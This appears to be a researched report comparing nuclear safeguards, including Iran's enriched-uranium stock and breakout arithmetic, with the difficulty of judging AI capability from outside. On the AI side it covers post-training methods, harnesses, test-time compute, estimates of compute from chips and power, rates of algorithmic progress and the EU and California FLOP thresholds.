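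The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It allows 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20%. It assumes that the state has already made and tested every other part of the weapon. *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify a stock of highly enriched uranium every month, and these short conversion times help explain why.

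### A worked breakout estimate

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Weapons-grade usually means about 90% uranium-235. Breakout time depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched it already is, and how fast its centrifuges work. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238.

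Iran is the best-known example. On 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

One significant quantity at 90% weighs 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kilograms. Suppose that the centrifuges leave behind waste containing 20% uranium-235. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the feed needed for one bomb is

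F = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) ≈ 48.6 kg

The whole stock would then be enough for nine bombs. Less wasteful enrichment would raise that to about ten, the number the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has given.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). For product P, waste W and feed F, in kilograms, the effort is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

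and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. With 27.8 kilograms of product, 20.8 of waste and 48.6 of feed, this comes to about 62 SWU. Starting from natural uranium and leaving waste at 0.3% would take about 5,400. A state that holds uranium at 60% has therefore already done almost 99% of the work.

A plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year would need about 23 days to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it started from 60% uranium, but more than five years if it started from natural uranium. The IAEA puts conversion at one to three weeks, so the total from 60% uranium would be four to six weeks if the rest of the weapon were ready. The 1,000 SWU figure is only an illustration, and doubling it would halve the enrichment time. Iran's true capacity is unknown because it has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge manufacturing and assembly workshops since February 2021.

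### Iran before and after June 2025

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had never tested a nuclear weapon, and no government said it had one. The day before, the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board cited Iran's failure to co-operate over undeclared material and activities, and said the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

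The stockpile was not in serious dispute, since inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms. The disagreement was about whether Iran was working on the rest of the bomb. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). But in March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps towards a weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. President Donald Trump said that Gabbard was wrong.

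The American and Israeli timelines overlapped, but the two assessments differed on whether Iran had begun to build a bomb. Measuring its uranium could not settle that. The stock was some evidence of intent, because Iran had no evident civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60%. But a government might also build up such a stock to gain leverage in negotiations, or to be able to make a bomb later. Grossi stressed in late 2025 that there was no evidence Iran had pursued a weapon, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA urges Iran to grant immediate access to nuclear material stocks*.

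The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. American analysts then lengthened their estimate to between nine months and a year, while Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". The strikes also ended the inspections that had produced the best evidence about the programme. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its staff. In September Iran agreed on terms for their return, but it cancelled the agreement in November. Iran still admitted inspectors to nearly all the undamaged sites at least once before the next war, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

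That war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. Three sources told Reuters that by May the American estimate was still nine months to a year. Much depends on the 440.9 kilograms, which nobody outside Iran can now account for. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, where commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic in early 2026. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

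The limited evidence does not suggest rapid rebuilding. Grossi said in the autumn of 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States had seen no "real activity" at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but would "absolutely" bomb it if strikes resumed. The lack of visible activity there is weak reassurance, because the site was dug to hide what happens inside it.

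Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia can veto any penalty, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* (2026). By November inspectors had not returned to Iran's main sites, apart from visits to the Bushehr power station. In early December there was still no peace deal, American ships were blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

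Iran now treats inspections as a danger. Its government accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for bombing, and The Business Times notes that attacks have twice followed IAEA findings. This does not show that the findings caused the attacks, but a government that expects another attack to follow new findings has a reason to keep inspectors away.

### Whether AI has a minimum

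A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy, so governments can monitor a nuclear programme without a test as long as inspectors can reach the material. A state with too little of either cannot have a bomb, however talented its scientists. The exact minimum is uncertain and depends on the design, but the physics behind it has not changed since 1945.

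The closest counterpart in AI is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Compute also depends on scarce equipment, and outsiders can partly measure it. But it can play the same role only if there is a minimum amount needed to build a model of a given ability, and if that minimum stays roughly fixed as training methods improve.

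## How an AI model gains ability without an outside event

That minimum falls as software improves. The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability drops about sixfold each year, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. If that rate held, a model that needs 10,000 chips for a training run today would need about 1,700 of the same chips next year and fewer than 300 the year after. Bomb designers have also reduced the plutonium in a weapon since 1945, but never nearly that fast.

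Developers also add ability to a model after its large training run has finished. They can use reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, training on a stronger model's outputs, better software around the model, or more computation each time someone uses it. Each of these methods needs less equipment than the original run, and some need none.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the long first training run, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This stage adds more ability than any other, because the model starts as random numbers and ends up able to write, translate and answer questions.

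Most leading AI companies keep their training schedules secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the timetable for one of its models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The team trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Then it trained two copies in parallel on a smaller set of text, merged them, and ran tests to decide which saved version to keep. Including a final stage for handling long documents, pretraining took about 47 days.

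A model's prediction error falls quickly at the start of a training run and then more and more slowly, so nothing abrupt happens on the last day. Engineers stop when they have used up the text, the budget or the time.

An outsider could notice the equipment, though a thousand H100s and their cooling draw only one to two megawatts, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. The largest companies train on far more chips, in data centres that satellites can photograph. Analysts can use the images to estimate roughly how much compute a company has, but it is much harder to tell from a building when a training run has ended or how good the resulting model is.

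### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model has seen many good answers but does not reliably produce them on request. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model solves a maths problem in two attempts out of eight, training makes the steps it took in those two more likely. Over many thousands of problems, models trained this way learn to write out long chains of working before they answer, and developers call these models reasoning models.

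Two DeepSeek models show roughly how much reinforcement learning can add. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and it built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained model that underlies V3. Epoch AI rates both on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7, and their 90% ranges do not overlap. Before reasoning models, the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year, so DeepSeek gained roughly a year's progress without a new pretraining run. Some of that gain comes from the extra computation R1 uses to write out its reasoning.

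Reinforcement learning can also continue after a model's release. The Olmo team's final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days. After publishing the model, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra training used about 4,700 chip-days, some 11% of the roughly 42,000 used for pretraining. The largest companies may spend a much bigger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, but they rarely give figures.

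The 224 chips would fit in 28 ordinary eight-chip servers, few enough to fit in one room. Even an outsider who knew about the room would have trouble telling whether the servers were training a model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders could measure R1's improvement because DeepSeek published the weights.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. Engineers may show the model examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Each run is short. The Olmo team could try a full range of settings for training on answer pairs in about 18 hours, using 64 chips for each job.

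In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, written before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the value of such improvements. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the estimated compute an unimproved model would have needed to score as well as the improved one.

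Toolformer's developers fine-tuned the model, which had 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times more compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates. The fine-tuning therefore improved its scores on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have, but took only about 0.1% of the compute used for the original training. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

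Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and were not highly confident in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences, improved at following instructions as much as if it had been trained on more than 3,900 times the compute, but it did not improve on many other language tests. The techniques in the review, such as using tools and reasoning step by step, have since become ordinary features of commercial products, and the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. DeepSeek's improvement from V3 to R1 is better evidence that cheap later training can raise ability broadly, because Epoch's index covers many kinds of test.

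Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. The stronger model, called the teacher, writes worked answers to many questions, and the weaker one, the student, learns to produce similar answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one such case produced a gain of about 10 and used about 2.5% of the student's original training compute.

Small models have continued to catch up with older large ones. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Epoch gives it a score of 145.0, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), which had the highest score of any model when it came out in March 2025. Distillation, better data and reinforcement learning may each explain part of the improvement, but nobody can tell from a score how much each contributed.

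Distillation leaves one distinctive trace, which is the large number of questions the teacher model has to answer. If a developer uses a competitor's commercial model as the teacher, the competitor can look for this traffic in its logs, though the developer may spread its requests over many accounts. If the teacher is the developer's own model, or an open-weight model running on the developer's computers, no outsider sees the questions.

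### The harness

Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation all change a model's weights, but a harness does not. A harness is the software that sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model outputs and returns the results. Because a model keeps no memory between requests, the harness also determines what information from earlier requests the model receives.

ARC Prize, an American foundation, runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 that consists of simple turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same levels. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on games that it does not publish. It used two harnesses and several settings for reasoning effort, which controls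 how much working the model writes before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

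The same model scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,500 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. The scores differed because of what the model could remember. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record of a game grows too long, it replaces the record with a summary (compaction).

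OpenAI had described the effect of both features six weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly, and its engineers reviewed the recorded games to find out why. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so at each turn Sol had to work the game out again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When the engineers kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

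No satellite could detect a change like this. The weights stay the same, the developer needs no new chips or buildings, and an engineer can make the change at a desk. A nuclear explosion with a larger yield produces a larger seismic signal, but Astra got its better result with less computation. It used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter across the games and settings that it solved with both harnesses. An analyst watching a data centre's electricity meter might have seen consumption fall when the model's score went up.

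The second harness either added ability or revealed ability the model already had, depending on what one wants to measure. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. OpenAI replies that tests should use the same settings as its products, since that is how customers use the model. OpenAI's approach is more useful to a government assessing a rival, because the rival will use whatever harness works best, though the government may not know which one that is.

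Even people with full access to the published scores mixed up the two tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

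People outside the company that trained a model can build harnesses too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system by three outside researchers, with a score of 100% on the public games for $2,986. The entry dates from July 2026, before Astra's release. Tycho lets a model hand part of the work to a second program, which builds a working simulation of the game and plans with it. The result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests because the researchers reported it themselves and could study the public games in advance.

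Some models can also extend their own harness. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fights and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that later training and added software can extend a model's abilities in ways its developers do not entirely foresee, and that a foreign government must also follow these changes from a distance.

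### More computation at the time of use

Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it more computation for each task. They can let it write out more steps before answering, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. The gain is immediate because it requires no further training.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 43 on its general index of ability at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and extra high, and 57 at maximum. The first increase in effort added 9 points, and the last added 2. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, such levelling off is typical of the models ARC Prize has tested at several settings.

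OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more computation on each answer. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, scores 161.7. That 3-point gain equals two to three months of progress at the recent rate, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The gains were smaller for earlier models, about 2 points for GPT-5.4 and half a point for o3.

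How much extra computation helps also depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, the same change raised its score from 98.0% to 98.6%. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

A developer would need more server time to run a model at its strongest setting, and a state would need a great deal of it to run thousands of copies that way. An outsider could observe the servers, but not what they were running. A company could take chips that had answered customers' questions in the afternoon and use them that night to run a few copies of its best model for much longer on each problem. The building would look the same and use about as much power.

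### A slope and a threshold

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen along a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models have set records, up to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All of them scored within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly eight weeks' progress.

The measured rate depends partly on the starting point. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130.0, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, a gain of about 16.5 points a year. That rate is higher because it includes the jump that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI's line for those models starts nearly 5 points above its line for the older kind, or about nine months' progress at the earlier rate. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a different method and put it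 in April 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI ability has grown in a straight line. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the data do not rule out continuing acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower.

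A government that wanted a threshold could choose a score on this line, but the numbers have no natural meaning. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, and earlier scores can move by a few points when it adds new models and tests. Suppose that in 2025 a government had decided to act when any model reached 160. Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 give several possible dates:

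| Rule for deciding that a model has reached 160 | First model | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the model's 90% range reaches 160 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 |
| The central estimate reaches 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 |
| The same, leaving out "Pro" versions | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| The whole 90% range is above 160 | None yet | – |

All four rules are reasonable, and the choice between them moves the date of the crossing by at least three months. A government would prefer the last rule if it worried more about false alarms, and the first if it worried more about reacting too late. The dates are also release dates, and the companies had their models earlier. A different index would give different dates, and the same index can change between editions. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 at maximum effort on 9 September, 4 points below the score on its page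 for the model, presumably because it had changed the mix of tests.

### Sudden jumps

Progress on single tasks can be much less smooth. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.43% on the benchmark's unpublished games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All three scores used the Standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but on Artificial Analysis's broad index, Astra was only 6 points ahead of Sol.

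Both results can be true, as the arithmetic behind such indexes shows. In the mathematics index that Epoch built for its 2026 report, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model whose ability is 3 units below the difficulty succeeds about 5% of the time. When its ability matches the difficulty it succeeds half the time, and 3 units above it succeeds about 95% of the time. If ability rises steadily and a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark's score stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply and then levels off. An index that combines many benchmarks of different difficulty averages these climbs into something closer to a line.

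Researchers have argued for years about whether AI models really gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed many tasks on which scores stayed close to chance and then rose sharply as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps, since many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were close to correct, its scores rose gradually instead of jumping.

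Suppose a task has twenty steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 97% it succeeds 54% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Accuracy per step improves gradually, but someone who counted only completed tasks would see the model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

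Schaeffer and his co-authors are probably right about many of the early examples, but their argument gives governments only limited reassurance. Many tasks that worry governments are all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes nineteen of the twenty steps into a military network has not got in, so the strict metric is the right one for that task. Some jumps also appear on broad measures. Reasoning models raised Epoch's whole index by nearly 5 points, and Davidson and colleagues noted that some improvements worked only once a model was large enough.

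Outsiders cannot see even a sudden jump in ability until someone tests the model and publishes the score. ARC Prize could report Astra's gain only because it had access to the model.

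## Estimating capability from chips, power and data centres

Outsiders can often see a developer's equipment even when they cannot test its models. Manufacturers report chip sales, builders need land and permits, and a large data centre needs a grid connection or its own power station. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the size of its cooling plant gives a rough check on its power supply.

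To judge a model's ability from these signs, an analyst has to estimate how many chips the power could run, how many calculations those chips could do, and how good a model those calculations could produce. The first two steps are ordinary engineering, and an analyst can roughly bound their errors. The last step depends mostly on software, which leaves no outward sign.

### From megawatts to calculations

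Suppose a rival's data centre draws 100 megawatts (MW), contains only Nvidia H100 chips, and spends three months training one model. The H100 is a convenient unit because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures real sites in "H100-equivalents".

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but the surrounding processors, storage, network and cooling also need power. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 for the other equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and losses, the average for specialised AI sites in the United States in 2023. That comes to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so 100 MW would run about 69,000 chips.

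The standard formula for training compute, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain for the EU, is

C = N × H × L × U

where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each in operations a second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put the H100's peak speed close to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the European Commission (2025) uses 989 trillion, which is almost the same. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so U is usually between 20% and 60%. Recent large runs have lasted two to four months. With 35% utilisation and 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is

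70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

IFP, an American think tank, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The imaginary site could repeat that run in about ten days.

Even if the analyst knew the number of chips exactly, the estimate of computing used would be uncertain, because it also depends on how long the run lasted and how heavily the chips were used. A two-month run at 20% utilisation comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a four-month run at 60% comes to 4.4 × 10²⁶, six times as much. The number of chips is uncertain too. For sites with Nvidia's newer GB200 equipment, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power rating by 2.44 instead of about 2.07, partly because it counts cooling at full load. Epoch also assumes that calculation per watt improves by 26% a year, so an analyst who dated a site's chips two years too early would miss more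 than a third of its computing power.

An analyst can also estimate the number of chips from spending. Epoch estimates the cost of a cluster by multiplying the price of its chips by 1.64 for the servers, by 1.23 for the network, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers get. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $1 billion of hardware would include about 19,000 chips.

The most doubtful assumption is that the whole site trained one model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes similar evidence from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose final runs made up a minority of their research spending on compute. If only a fifth of the imaginary site's chips had trained the model, the estimate of its training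 compute would fall to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the site's electricity bill would be much the same.

### A year of better software

The same 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP will produce a better model next year than this year. Researchers describe this using effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software and data. If improved methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with a third of the compute it used to need, each FLOP counts as three.

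Published estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used a statistical model of language models' prediction errors to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, about a threefold gain each year. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute required fell. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The essay's overall guess for the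 following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

After reviewing these and other studies, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settled on a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Applied to the imaginary site, the rates give these results for an identical training run one year later:

| Estimate | Gain in a year | Effective compute of the run |
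|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest. If the length of the run and the utilisation are also unknown, the range widens to between about 2 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁸, a factor of more than 100, even though the analyst knows the building's power supply exactly.

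The larger figures overstate a leading developer's gains because MIRI was measuring catch-up, or how little compute developers need to repeat what others have already done. Catching up is easier partly because of distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the teacher first, and distillation does not make the student more capable than the teacher.

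The larger figures are the relevant ones for a state that is following a leader. A developer that needed 100 MW this year could match its own result next year with about 33 MW if the requirement fell threefold, about 6 MW if it fell 16-fold, and less than 2 MW if it fell 60-fold. Neither the police nor a satellite analyst would have reason to notice a 2 MW building.

None of these rates is very reliable. Outsiders often have to guess a model's training compute, and only a few models are available at each level of ability. Epoch gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be an absurd efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Developers also tune their models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which makes progress look faster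 than it is.

Another difficulty is that software gains may depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. They suggest that two changes account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023: the Transformer itself, and a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale.

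If that is right, a state without many chips cannot make up for the shortage at the frontier by hiring clever programmers, because the best methods help most when compute is plentiful. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extended the trend to a scale a hundred thousand times larger. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch points out that models improved considerably in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

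### When the size of the run misled

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, only months after o1's release and with less training compute. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised" (quoted in AI Frontiers). DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 1.45 kW each, they would draw about 3 MW.

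The officials were surprised, but a careful count of chips might not have misled them. R1 was catching up with a model already on sale, which is where the compute requirement falls fastest, and DeepSeek had released V3 a few weeks earlier. An analyst who knew how many chips DeepSeek had and expected software to improve several-fold each year would have been less surprised than one who wrongly assumed that matching an American model takes a data centre as large as the American ones.

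GPT-5 is a harder case for anyone who judges a model by the size of its training run. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, although GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as programming.

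Epoch attributes this to OpenAI spending more on reinforcement learning. Until reasoning models appeared in late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

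OpenAI's total compute was a better guide to GPT-5's capability than the compute used for the model's final training run. Epoch estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. An analyst could have correctly predicted a better model from the growth of OpenAI's data centres, but would have expected a worse one from the size of GPT-5's training run.

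Large training runs can also produce disappointing models. Epoch notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its competitors on benchmarks. An intelligence agency that assumed the company with the largest training run of 2025 had the most capable model might have been wrong.

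Epoch thought that the fall in training compute would be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would need more than GPT-4.5, but developers are now using their compute differently. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training budget on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the compute attempting problems, as it does when serving customers. Developers may be able to spread this work over several smaller sites, whereas pretraining works best on one large cluster of closely connected chips. An analyst who looked only for giant clusters could then miss a growing share of training.

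Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Both projects would use the same chips and most of the same buildings.

### FLOP thresholds in law

Some governments have written compute thresholds into law. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

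The EU's threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest with evidence of what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In the United States, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the same number (discussed in Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The imaginary 100 MW site would pass the EU's threshold on the fifth day of its run and California's on the 48th.

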